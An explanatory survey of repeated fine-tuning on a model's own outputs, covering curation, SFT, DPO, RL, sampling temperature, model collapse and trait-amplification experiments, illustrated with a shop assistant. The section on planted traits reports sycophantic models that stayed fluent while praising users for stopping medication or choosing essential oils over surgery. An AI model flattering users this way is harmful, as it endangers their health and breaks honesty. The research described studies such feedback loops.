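# Finding new data for repeated fine-tuning, and the feedback loops that arise when models train on their own outputs

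## The retraining loop and its parts

Repeated fine-tuning means training a language model further, in rounds, on examples that an earlier version of the same model helped produce or choose. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of writing, which teaches it to continue text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as answering questions politely. A model in daily use soon produces more text than its developers could pay people to write. Some of that text ends up in the next training set, either by design or because nobody kept it out.

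Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant and fine-tunes it every month. Last month the assistant answered 200,000 questions. Customers gave a thumbs up to 15,000 of the answers, and staff rewrote 2,000 that had gone wrong. The team has to decide what to put in the next training set. It could use all 200,000 answers, only the ones customers liked, or only the 2,000 corrections, which are few but written by people. It also has to decide whether to reuse last month's training set.

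### One round

Whatever the team decides, the round has the same parts:

```
prompts → answers sampled from p_t → selection by w(x) → D_{t+1} → training → p_{t+1}
```

The new model then answers next month's prompts, and the round begins again.

Here p_t is the output distribution of the model at round t, which is the list of all possible answers to a question with the probability of each. A language model writes an answer by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating, so every complete answer has some probability. Training changes these probabilities. If customers ask the shop's assistant a hundred times whether they can return a pair of shoes, perhaps 70 answers will quote the returns policy, 25 will offer an exchange and 5 will promise a refund on the spot.

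The letter x stands for one example, a prompt together with its answer, and D_t for the set of examples that produced the model of round t. Between p_t and D_{t+1} sits the curator: whoever or whatever decides which examples enter training. The probability that the curator keeps x is w(x). If the team trains on everything, w(x) is 1 for every answer. If the answers are computer programs and the team keeps those that run correctly, w(x) is 1 or 0. A thumbs-up button gives something in between. Among the answers that get through, the share of x is

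```
w(x) · p_t(x) / Σ_y w(y) · p_t(y)
```

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Say customers click thumbs up on 10% of the policy quotations and exchange offers but on 40% of the instant refunds. Out of a hundred answers, 7 quotations, 2.5 exchange offers and 2 refunds get through on average. Instant refunds were 5% of what the assistant produced, and they are 17% of what it will train on. Nobody decided that the shop should give more refunds.

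Many laboratories sample several answers to each prompt and keep only the best, so an answer's chance of being kept depends on the other answers as well as on itself. In that case, w(x) is an average over the other answers that might be sampled alongside x.

Self-generated data consists of answers sampled from the model or its predecessors. Fresh data carries information from outside the loop, such as staff corrections, new human writing, measurements, or test results. Text from another model can also come from outside the loop. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta fine-tuned a small model, Muse Glimmer, on filtered outputs of its larger model, Muse Spark. The training text was machine-generated, but it passed only from the larger model to the smaller one.

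### What training does with an example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats every example as an answer to imitate. For each token of the answer, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it. In plain SFT, a curator can leave out a bad answer but cannot mark it as bad, and so influences training only through w(x). The examples also stay fixed while the model moves towards them. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with repeated training on a model's own samples, where the target is the model's current distribution and shifts whenever the model does.

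Preference training works on pairs: a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Most versions of it rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference between the scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
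```

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding five points to every score doesn't change these percentages. The formula can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Developers use the formula in two ways. They can train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, by fitting its scores to the recorded choices of people or machines. Or they can skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices more probable under Bradley-Terry. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

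DPO trains on the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 models, describes adding an SFT-like term for the chosen answers, partly to prevent this.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own examples during training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes sampling a problem, letting the model attempt it several times, and updating the weights according to the quality of the solutions. The group-based methods now common make answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt and less likely if they score below it.

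An RL run is a retraining loop with very short rounds. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models, each RL step samples 16 answers to each of 1,568 prompts, about 25,000 in all. A grader scores the answers, the weights are updated, and the next step samples from the updated model. The engineers drop any prompt on which all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, because those answers offer no contrast to learn from. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that, for the larger of the two models, sampling took 43.8% of the RL cost, weight updates 43.5% and grading 12.7%.

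Filtered SFT, which trains a model on only the answers that pass a check, is closely related to RL. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that it moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, one of the oldest RL algorithms, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If the shop fine-tunes on the answers that customers liked, it is doing a form of RL, even though nobody there has defined a reward.

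### Where a round starts and what it keeps

The loop's behavior over time depends a good deal on whether each round restarts from the original model or continues from the model the last round produced. If it restarts, only the data carries over between rounds, whereas if it continues, the weights also carry over the effects of earlier rounds, including effects that no example in the current set would produce.

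The other choice is whether to replace the old training set each round or accumulate data by keeping the old set and adding to it. Suppose the shop began with 10,000 human-written answers and adds 10,000 of the assistant's own each month. If it replaces the set, the human answers are gone after one round. If it accumulates data, they still make up a tenth of the set after nine rounds.

Researchers and companies have used every combination. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the previous one's answers. They restarted training for each generation in their SFT runs and continued training the latest model in their main DPO runs. Corrêa and colleagues gave a model planning puzzles, kept the valid solutions from all generations, and kept training the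 latest model.

| | Replacing | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| **Restarting** | SFT runs of Roe and colleagues: the original model trains on the newest answers only | Reward model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: the pre-trained model trains on all comparisons so far |
| **Continuing** | Main DPO runs of Roe and colleagues: the last model trains on a new set of pairs | Corrêa and colleagues: the last model trains on valid solutions from every generation |

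Real pipelines also mix the options. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model whose developers replaced an old answer with a new one only when the reward model scored the new one higher.

### Reproduction, collapse, drift and amplification

At least four different things can happen to the shop's assistant when it is trained on its own output. People often describe them all by saying that the model "degrades" or "feeds on itself".

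- **Reproduction:** the new model behaves like the old one. The assistant apologised in 12% of its answers in January and still does so in about 12% in December.
- **Collapse:** quality or variety falls over the rounds. By December the assistant handles the ten commonest complaints and has lost the ability to deal with a recall notice or a gift voucher from abroad.
- **Drift:** behaviour moves steadily in one direction, whether or not quality suffers. Answers grow by a few words each month and remain correct.
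- **Amplification:** a particular trait grows from round to round. Flattery turns up in 3% of answers in January, 6% in February and 12% in March.

The labels overlap because amplification is a kind of drift, though drift can also mean that a trait fades. But the problems they describe need different measurements. A test of factual accuracy would miss the longer answers, and a count of flattering phrases would not reveal that the assistant had lost information about gift vouchers.

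Definitions also vary between authors, most of all for collapse. Some researchers use "collapse" to mean that rare cases disappear from the output, and others use it to mean rising error on real text. To measure amplification, Roe and colleagues had a second model score each answer for the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification only if, in at least one cycle from the fourth onwards, the average score was at least 15 points above that of the first model given the trait. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scoring. A slower rise would not count, though it might well matter to a company.

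### The loop as ordinary practice

Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each one, annotators held conversations with several of Meta's current models, compared two answers at every turn and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. It then sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used the reward model to pick one. These answers went into the SFT set along with other synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated material. SFT started from the pre-trained model and was followed by DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

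The Llama 3 engineers report that most of their training data was model-generated and that they had to clean it. Data from the early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so they wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples. The selection process caused another problem. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged coding answers for correctness and style, and the engineers kept only those with a perfect score. Benchmark results at first got worse, because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. In the notation above, w(x) had unintentionally come to depend on the difficulty of the question. The engineers then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. They also found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers did not help and could do harm, so they ran the code and kept only the dialogues that passed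 every check.

Since 2024 the rounds have mostly changed form rather than disappeared. DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how each stage supplies training data for the next. One motive is speed, since RL on long tasks is slow. *GLM-4.5* (2025) ran RL until progress levelled off, replaced the original SFT answers with answers from the RL-trained model, trained a better SFT model on them and resumed RL on harder tasks. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) followed a similar plan but restarted from the clean pre-training checkpoint. It sampled four answers per question from the RL-trained model, filtered them down to about a million examples and retrained the checkpoint on these before a second stage of RL.

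Not every current pipeline repeats its stages like this. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained a separate specialist model for each field, using SFT and then RL. They then distilled the specialists into a single model by training it to match their output probabilities. The repetition happens within the RL stage. Xiaomi used a similar design for an earlier model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes that the combined model could go back through the specialist stage to produce stronger teachers, but presents this as a possibility rather than something Xiaomi did.

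Cursor runs perhaps the closest real counterpart to the shop, with much shorter rounds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues dated March 2026, describes the cycle. Cursor serves a version of its coding model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours. One reason to keep it short is that the training data then comes almost entirely from the model being updated.

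The shop has a month to think, and it faces most of the same problems. If it trains on everything the assistant wrote, will the assistant stay the same, or will small copying errors add up, and how fast? How many staff corrections would it take to stop a decline, and where can the team find new examples once the staff cannot write enough? What changes when the team uses customers' clicks, a test suite or another model to choose which answers to keep? If the assistant has already started to change in an unwanted way, how would the team notice, and which part of the loop should it cut?

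## Why a model trained on its own unselected outputs changes little

Suppose the shop trains its assistant on all 200,000 answers the assistant wrote last month, unedited. The new assistant will behave almost exactly like the old one, because SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in the data, and each kind of answer appears there about as often as the old assistant already gave it. A few lines of algebra make this precise and show where to look when somebody reports that training on a model's own outputs changed it.

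### The best fit to a model's answers is the model itself

Write q for the output distribution of the model in training, and suppose the answers x come from the old model, p_t. With plenty of answers, the average log-probability that SFT tries to raise is

```
E[log q(x)] = Σ_x p_t(x) · log q(x)
            = −H(p_t) − KL(p_t‖q)
```

The second line follows from adding and subtracting Σ p_t(x) · log p_t(x). The entropy H(p_t) measures how varied the old model's answers are. It doesn't depend on q, so training can't affect it. What training can affect is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p_t:

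```
KL(p_t‖q) = Σ_x p_t(x) · log [ p_t(x) / q(x) ]
```

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1. Setting z = q(x)/p_t(x) shows that −KL is at most Σ (q(x) − p_t(x)), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when q and p_t agree on every answer, so the old model is the best possible fit to its own answers.

The answers to the returns question are 70% policy quotations, 25% exchange offers and 5% instant refunds. A model that copies this mix exactly scores −0.746 in natural logarithms. A model that gives 60%, 25% and 15% scores −0.799, and one that gives 80%, 18% and 2% scores −0.781. Every other mix also scores lower than the exact copy.

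If the shop continues from last month's weights, the model starts at this optimum. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that the expected gradient, the average direction in which training pushes the weights θ, is then zero:

```
E[∇ log p_θ(x)] = Σ_x p_θ(x) · ∇p_θ(x) / p_θ(x)
                = ∇ Σ_x p_θ(x) = ∇1 = 0
```

Each training example still changes the model. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each of the three answers, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. An instant refund in the training set raises the refund score by 0.95 units, and any other answer lowers it by 0.05. On average, a hundred answers contain five refunds, so the increases total 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and cancel the decreases, which total 95 × 0.05 = 4.75.

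Customers wrote last month's questions, so those are fresh. But SFT trains only on the answers, and the cancellation holds separately for each question.

A restarted model instead begins at the original distribution, p_0, and has to learn p_t. With enough examples and training, it does. If training stops early, the model ends up somewhere between the two, and any habit the assistant has picked up since the original model becomes weaker. Incomplete copying in a restarted loop therefore tends to move the model back towards p_0. Whether or not the model is restarted, a real training set is a finite sample from p_t. It may contain slightly too many refunds one month and too few the next, and these sampling errors can add up over many rounds.

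### No new knowledge without an outside source

Suppose the shop has just shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, and the assistant still tells customers 30. Could it learn the new period from its own answers? Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, answer this kind of question with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let X stand for the facts the model should know and Z_t for its weights at round t. Without outside input, the loop forms a chain:

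```
X → Z_t → D_{t+1} → Z_{t+1}
```

Each item depends on those further left only through its immediate neighbour. The new training set can reflect the returns period only as far as the old weights do. Mutual information, written I(X;Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. For this chain the theorem gives

```
I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)
```

The proof splits the information that both sets of weights together hold about X in two ways:

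```
I(X; Z_t, Z_{t+1}) = I(X; Z_t)     + I(X; Z_{t+1} | Z_t)
                   = I(X; Z_{t+1}) + I(X; Z_t | Z_{t+1})
```

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who already has the old weights learns nothing more about X from the new ones, so the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

Random sampling doesn't remove this limit. Among 200,000 answers, a few may give the period as 14 days by luck, but others will give it as 10 or 21, and nothing in the loop marks 14 as correct. A staff correction would supply that information from outside the loop. If S is such an outside signal, the bound rises to I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t), where the added term is the information S provides about X beyond what the old weights contained.

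Li and colleagues go further and call model collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop. The inequality alone does not imply collapse, because a model could satisfy it and still retain everything it has learned. To explain an actual loss, they also need finite samples, limited capacity or imperfect training, and they appeal to all three.

The bound also allows the model's behaviour to change. Li and colleagues describe, from work still in progress, a judge model that had to infer its own criteria for a good answer and was then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. Although the answers under review stayed the same, it accepted fewer at each iteration until it was rejecting nearly all of them. The observation comes without figures and would need a fuller account, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a model stays the same if it gains no new information.

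### Making better use of what the model has

Mutual information does not account for how hard something is to work out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in this sense a computer that works out good moves learns nothing that the rules did not already contain, even though it plays much better. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power and argues that processing existing data can create information they can use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts a version of this claim in which more computation can reveal what fixed data imply, but never more than the data contain.

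A language model may also recognise a good answer more reliably than it writes one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call training that uses this ability "sharpening". The model scores its own candidate answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the next model produces in one attempt what the old one needed many attempts to find. Because the model selects among its own outputs, sharpening does more than copy them.

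Such gains can run out quickly. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for 15 rounds in which one part of the system wrote mathematics questions, another answered them, and the majority answer was treated as correct. After each round, they fitted a small language model to that round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. The difference had fallen to zero by round 3. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9.

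### Temperature as a hidden curator

The algebra assumed that the training answers come from p_t itself. Often they don't, because developers usually adjust a model's probabilities before sampling from it. For the Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the recommended settings include a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. Temperature T changes the probability of each possible next token v as follows:

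```
p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)
```

At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens become likelier, and above 1 the probabilities move closer together.

Suppose the shop's assistant opens 60% of its replies with "Thanks" and 40% with "Sorry". Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. If the next model copies these samples perfectly and the team again samples at temperature 0.5, the new probabilities are squared and rescaled in turn.

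| Round | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 62 / 38 | 69 / 31 |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 65 / 35 | 84 / 16 |
| 3 | 60 / 40 | 69 / 31 | 96 / 4 |

Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule that temperatures multiply across rounds. Three rounds at 0.5 have the same effect as sampling the first model once at 0.125. The milder setting of 0.8 narrows the outputs more slowly, but after ten rounds "Thanks" would still open about 98% of replies.

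In the notation of the loop, sampling one of these tokens at temperature 0.5 amounts to sampling it at temperature 1 and keeping it with probability w(v) = p_t(v), so more common tokens are kept more often. Even if the team trains on every output it samples, the lower temperature has already selected for whatever the assistant does most. If the more probable answer is usually right, this selection raises accuracy. If the assistant says 30 days more often than 14, the selection will remove the occasional 14.

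Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the three answers to the returns question were single tokens, top-p at 0.8 would keep only the policy quotation and the exchange offer, which together make up 95% of the probability, and the instant refund would disappear from the training set in one round.

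### Reports that copying helps

These settings explain much of an otherwise puzzling result. Zhang and colleagues at Apple took about 10,000 competitive programming problems and had a model write one solution to each. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs to check whether they were correct. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, the larger Qwen3 instruction model went from solving 42.4% on the first attempt to 55.3%. The other five models in the study improved by between 2 and 8 percentage points.

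The researchers also changed how they sampled from that Qwen3 model. They generated the training answers at temperature 1.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8, and tested the trained model at temperature 0.9, although the recommended setting for the original was 0.7. They had derived the zero gradient themselves to explain why their method needs a changed target.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, such as the value that completes a comparison, but many wrong tokens share a little probability. At others several continuations would work, such as a loop or a recursive call. Truncation removes the wrong tokens at the first kind of position, while the high temperature spreads probability more evenly among the good options at the second. Changing the temperature of the original model did not give the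 same result. Across the range of settings they tried, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

To test whether the benefit came from good example programs, they also trained a model on answers sampled at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of these answers contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish halfway through. The model still reached 48.1%. That figure is the best of many combinations of checkpoint and temperature, picked using the benchmark itself, though several neighbouring combinations came within a point or two. The gain more likely came from a reshaping of the token probabilities than from correct solutions in the data.

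None of this brings in outside facts, apart from a small amount of information from benchmark scores, which the researchers used to search for good temperatures and which depend on which programs work. The two largest Qwen3 models kept roughly their old scores on other tests, but the smaller Qwen3 instruction model fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell programming. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost all of its already low score in a mathematics competition because it often wrote code when the answer should have been a number. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round. If a team ran three rounds at a temperature of 1.6, the temperatures would multiply to about 4.1 among the tokens that survive truncation, and a setting that helped once could easily do harm.

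In *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training*, Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models better at following instructions by training them on data the models had generated. But they also trained each model to criticise its answers and used the criticism to control the quality of the data, so the data was selected. They warn that unfiltered self-generated data can easily make a model worse.

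### Planted traits over many rounds

The theory would be wrong if a model with an odd habit became odder each time it trained on its own answers. Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested this directly. Their title uses the mathematical term "idempotent", which describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

They trained models to show one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment" (trained with examples of risky financial advice). For each trait, they fine-tuned a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of machine-written examples, often a couple of dozen. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training set for the first restarted round.

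Traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing. Traits did grow by the required 15 points with very small training sets, but erratically. A "lucky" model seeded with 24 examples became steadily luckier when each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. If the loop steadily pushed traits to grow, two extra seed examples should hardly matter.

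The researchers then imitated pre-training on web text. They gave the models neutral openings instead of questions and let them write whole documents. They tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found 12 cases of amplification across 270 trials. The two main examples of amplification appeared with 30 documents per round and disappeared with 50.

They also reran SFT cases that had amplified, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified again. Of those 43, 36 were hopelessness runs, and none were lucky or Nvidia runs. When they retrained the seed model too, only one of 170 reruns amplified. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is. The hopelessness seed model barely showed the trait with 14 seed examples but showed it strongly with 16, so a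 retrained seed model often never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

When a trait did grow under SFT, the writing usually became incoherent. One "lucky" model scored near the maximum with answers that were mostly lucky emojis, and hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. This would make many runaway loops easy to notice, but sycophancy was a worrying exception. Some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

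Roe and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small. They used small training sets, single questions rather than conversations, and two model families. They measured each trait with only 12 questions, and one model, GPT-4o-mini, did all the scoring. For the Nvidia trait, it scored general caution because the researchers thought a view on one company's shares was too narrow to survive many rounds. Using ten or a hundred times more examples made little difference, but they don't claim that this holds at the scale of pre-training. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a political bias grew when GPT-2, an older language model, trained repeatedly on its own political articles. The results fit the algebra well but don't establish what happens in a commercial pipeline.

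### Why continued DPO amplified traits

The DPO experiments, by contrast, strengthened some traits. In each round of the main, continued runs, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, as if users always preferred the newest version. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Lucky grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Most of those runs stayed coherent, and their wording became more varied at first. However, average sentence length collapsed in a bliss run that Roe and colleagues examined closely.

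This follows from the zero-gradient argument. At the start of a round the model is identical to its DPO reference, so every pair has equal weight, and training raises the probability of chosen answers as strongly as it lowers that of rejected ones. The chosen answers are the model's own, so the updates from them cancel on average. The remaining updates move the model away from the original model's answers. The cancellation wasn't exact in Roe and colleagues' runs because they sampled at temperature 0.8.

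Suppose the shop's original assistant flattered customers in 3% of its answers and the current one does so in 6%. Each training pair has a chosen answer from the current assistant and a rejected one from the original. If flattery is controlled by one adjustable score, as with refunds above, the chosen answers in a hundred pairs contribute 6 × 0.94 − 94 × 0.06 = 0. The rejected answers contribute 97 × 0.06 − 3 × 0.94 = 3, an upward push equal to the gap between 6% and 3%. If flattery reaches 12%, the push rises to 9. The more the model differs from the original, the harder the next round pushes it away. DPO's β term does little to stop this, because each round uses the latest model as the reference.

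Taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, instead of the original, also produced reliable growth. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they trained the same Qwen3 model continuously on its own documents, without rejected examples. The growth needed both the carried-over weights and training that consistently favored newer answers over older ones.

Restarting each DPO round from the original model mostly removed the effect. The first push is just as large, because the rejected answers now cancel out and the chosen ones contribute 6 × 0.97 − 94 × 0.03 = 3. But the model starts each round back at 3% flattery, so last month's movement remains only as a few extra flattering examples.

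This protection depends on keeping the rounds short. If training on such pairs ran all the way to its optimum, a restarted model would have the distribution

```
q(x) ∝ p_0(x) · [ p_t(x) / p_0(x) ]^(1/β)
```

With β at 0.4, the largest value Roe and colleagues used, flattery at 3% in the original model and 6% in the chosen answers would rise to about 16% in the new model. Their main restarted runs stopped far short of this, with at most 160 pairs, each seen once, and a learning rate that fell during the round. When they held the learning rate constant and used many more pairs, scores rose somewhat, then levelled off after the second round. They recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another and watching for undesirable traits that human graders tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

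## How copying errors build up over generations

Sampling errors in a finite training set build up within a single run of the loop, because an answer that drops out of the set cannot easily return. The errors favour no particular direction, so they would average out across many hypothetical runs.

### A phrase that goes missing

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the assistant's answers mentions that the shop resoles boots, and the team trains the next model on 1,000 unselected answers. The chance that none of them mentions resoling is

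```
(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%
```

In 37% of cases, the training set contains no mention of resoling, so a model that copies it exactly will never mention resoling again. In the other 63%, the set contains 1.6 mentions on average, which keeps the average across all cases at one. After ten rounds, the phrase has vanished in 84% of runs. In the remaining 16%, it appears about 6.3 times per thousand answers, so the average across all runs is still one.

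Common answers can also disappear, but more slowly. If the loop ran for long enough with a fixed number of samples per round, each run would end with only one kind of answer to the returns question. That answer would be the policy quotation in 70% of runs, the exchange offer in 25% and the instant refund in 5%, matching their starting shares. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the general argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Chance eventually makes all the samples in a run the same, and exact copying can't restore any variety after that.

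How soon a phrase disappears depends on the size of the sample. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that a word occurring λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) probability of surviving k rounds of exact copying. With 200,000 answers a month, the shop would expect 200 mentions of resoling, and the phrase would have at least an 86% chance of lasting a hundred months. A larger training set mostly changes which phrases are at risk. A phrase that appears in only one of the 200,000 answers still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, and language contains many phrases that rare.

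The calculation overstates what chance alone does if the team restarts each round from the original model. A language model gives every possible answer some probability instead of copying its training data exactly, so a lost phrase could in principle reappear. The restarted model also keeps whatever it originally learned about resoling, and training on a thousand answers that don't mention it may not erase this.

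### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the lengths of the assistant's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 30, which makes the variance 900. A very simple model estimates the mean and variance from 100 answers, then generates the next 100 lengths from the fitted curve. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting, picks the curve that makes the observed lengths most probable. Its variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean x̄, and this comes out slightly too small, because the sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean μ:

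```
average of (x − μ)²  =  average of (x − x̄)²  +  (x̄ − μ)²
        σ²           =  E[new variance]      +  σ²/n
E[new variance]      =  (1 − 1/n) · σ²
```

The second line replaces each term of the first with its expected value. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 37%. The other 63% becomes variance between runs, because each run's mean also drifts at random. One shop's answers might end up averaging about 100 words and another's about 140, with both sets varying less in length than the original answers.

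The standard correction for the low estimate is to divide the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 900 in every generation, but the variance in almost every individual run still shrinks towards zero.

This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, so its average is 1. A rise and a fall, in either order, multiply the variance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and these small losses compound over many rounds. A few runs happen to draw enough large factors to keep the average across all runs from falling. The figures below show the share of the original variance that remains for samples of 100 from a bell curve, where "typical" means the median run.

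| Rounds | Divide by 100: average | Divide by 100: typical | Divide by 99: average | Divide by 99: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

With the correction, about 6% of runs have more variance after 500 rounds than they started with, and these runs keep the average variance at 100% of its starting value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the corrected variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The correction still slows the decline, as the table shows. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) applies the same idea to deep generative models and finds that removing estimator bias delays their collapse.

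In a typical corrected run with samples of 100, the standard deviation takes about 450 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original value. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the sample size, so with one round a month and 200,000 answers per round, the same fall would take about 75,000 years. Chance alone is therefore no practical threat to the shop for a broad property such as answer length.

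The decline can even stop if the sample grows with each generation. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a slight, steady increase in the length of training is enough to stop it for languages with discrete choices. For the bell curve, using 100 answers in the first round, 400 in the second, 900 in the third and so on would preserve 98% of the variance on average, however long the loop ran.

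### Errors that more samples don't fix

Shumailov and colleagues call the result of such errors model collapse. Early in the collapse, the model loses rare outcomes, the tails of the distribution. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variance. They trace the process to three sources of error, the main one being finite samples.

Another source of error is a limited model class. Suppose the assistant's answers are either about 40 words long or about 200. A single bell curve can't represent both groups, and the best fit centres on 120 words, a length the assistant hardly ever used. Sampling more answers would not help. On its own, though, this error happens only once, because the next bell curve can match the previous one perfectly. A more flexible model would avoid the error but might fit the noise in each sample more closely.

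The third source is imperfect training. Even with endless data and a flexible model, the optimisation method may favour some solutions over others, or the training objective may reward something other than a faithful copy. This error can go in the same direction every round. If training makes the resoling phrase 5% less likely each time, its frequency falls to 36% of the original after 20 rounds, and a larger sample won't slow the decline.

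### The early experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested how the errors affect a language model by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

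The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial training set as large as the real one. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on this set, used that model to generate the next set in the same way, and ran the whole experiment five times. In the version that kept no real text after the first generation, they trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and reported "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points over the original 34, though a starting point of 20 seems inconsistent with the 34. Either way, the later models still scored far better than the untuned model's 115, so they had learned part of the task from machine-written text.

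Another version mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation. Shumailov and colleagues describe its decline as minor but don't give a figure. They also trained this version for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

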